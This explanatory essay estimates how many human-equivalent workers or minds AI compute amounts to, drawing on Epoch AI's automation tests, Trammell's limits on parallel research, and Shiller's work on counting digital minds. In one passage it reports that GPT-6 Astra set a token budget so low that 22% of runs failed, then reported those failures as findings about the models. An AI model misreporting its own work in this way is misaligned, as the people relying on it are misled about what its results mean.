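Epoch AI tried this on its own jobs for the Epoch Automation Reports. It gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to employees. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

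Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so 65% does not amount to two thirds of a worker. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style but produced a chart with too much information to read easily.

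In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, met the employee standard either.

GPT-6 Astra also solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, but those were fully stated and had checkable answers, while Epoch AI's tasks required the models to gather context and use judgement. Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong*, a page listing Hong's publications, similarly summarises the October result as showing that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the open-ended parts they would need to master to take over a job completely.

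A harder test of research produced a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that asks agents to invent a new machine-learning technique. It compares their results with a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which human researchers had published in a paper the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for their experiments. It isn't clear that more power would have helped. However, this early version of the evaluation compared agents with only one human invention, so it is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

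These results don't show that the counts are fictional. Epoch AI removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. People are handing tasks to AI one at a time, which fits a definition of "human-equivalent" that covers only tasks the AI can do.

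In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says AI is now "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. But Mollick points out that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

If a person still has to check and repair the work, both the number of people and the number of chips limit output. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes a tenth of the time the task would have taken without AI. One person can then get through at most ten people's work, however many agents the power supply can run. The hundred million knowledge workers in the United States could do the work of at most a billion people. Li and Bye's DeepSeek agents could work as many hours as 8 billion people, so nobody would be available to check seven eighths of their work. The real share of time spent on checking and repair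 must vary a lot between tasks.

The conversion from tokens to workdays, which relies on GPT-5's results from 2025, will also need regular revision. METR has since reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). As models take on longer and less clearly defined work, it gets harder to estimate how many human hours a given number of tokens replaces.

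### Work that doesn't divide

Multiplying one agent by a million also assumes that a million agents do a million times as much. Li and Bye compare their agents with employees by hours alone. That is reasonable for translation or bookkeeping, where each job is separate and there are more to do as long as people want them done, but it is much less safe for research.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but two research teams with the same plan will make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

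Economists' usual models allow for diminishing returns but not for a limit. They assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. If that proportion is 41%, the 10,000-fold range in C, which is a little over 13 doublings, becomes a 100-fold range in the speed of research. So even without a limit, estimates of research speed differ much less than estimates of the number of minds.

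Trammell thinks there is also a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install and test them, and then start again from what they have learned. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for using them all at once. He gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as one example of such technology.

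A limit on how many automated researchers a company can usefully employ could make much of the dispute over C irrelevant to research. If the limit were 100,000, research would go equally fast whether C is 10^13, where a gigawatt runs 20 million human-equivalents, or 10^15, where it runs 200,000. C would still limit research if it were 10^17, because a gigawatt would then run only 2,000.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their code and records immediately. Trammell accepts that switching from human to machine researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But the copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Still, he expects that training could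 eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

His argument is partly a reply to the view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will become much faster as a result. Trammell also expects automation to speed up research greatly. The crux is whether progress then keeps accelerating, and in his model that depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

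- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it changes nothing and the usual forecasts hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which is right. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. Until someone runs this test, a count of automated researchers is much weaker evidence about the speed of progress than a count of automated translators is about the amount of translation.

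### One mind or thousands

Dividing a data centre's capacity into workers also leaves open how many minds are at work. This makes no difference to estimates of labour, because a rack that fixes 4,000 different programs at once does the work of 4,000 sessions whether or not each one is called a mind. It matters when the aim is to count beings, for example because some of them might deserve moral consideration.

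The difficulty comes from batching, because no part of the hardware belongs to one session. The sessions share the model's weights and differ mainly in their KV caches.

Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what follows if such a computation would be conscious when run alone. Drawing on philosophical debates about what makes someone the same person over time, Shiller sets out two answers, one on which a single cluster of chips can hold many minds with interwoven computations and another on which it holds at most one. Shiller finds both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

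The choice changes the number by 3.6 powers of ten, almost as much as the whole of Carlsmith's range. A gigawatt powers about 6,500 racks of 72 GB300s. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the benchmark's rate, each rack serves about 4,140 sessions, for a total of 27 million. If each rack is a cluster in Shiller's sense and holds at most one mind, the gigawatt runs at most about 6,500 minds. The chips do exactly the same work in both cases. Better measurements of chips or neurons wouldn't settle which count is right. The boundary of a cluster is also arbitrary, because an operator can spread one copy of a model over more racks or fewer.

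The problem doesn't arise for simulated brains that each have their own synaptic weights, at least while they run on separate hardware. It could be less severe for language models if learning on the job changed each copy's weights, though the copies might still share most of their weights.

Shiller (2026) takes a more practical approach in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Shiller defines digital minds as AI systems with traits that people can observe directly, such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral consideration. Shiller estimates their future numbers both from how widely people might adopt them for various uses and from trends in chip production and efficiency. The estimate based on adoption could be far lower than the one based on chips, because a data centre can use its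 power to run software that has no personality.
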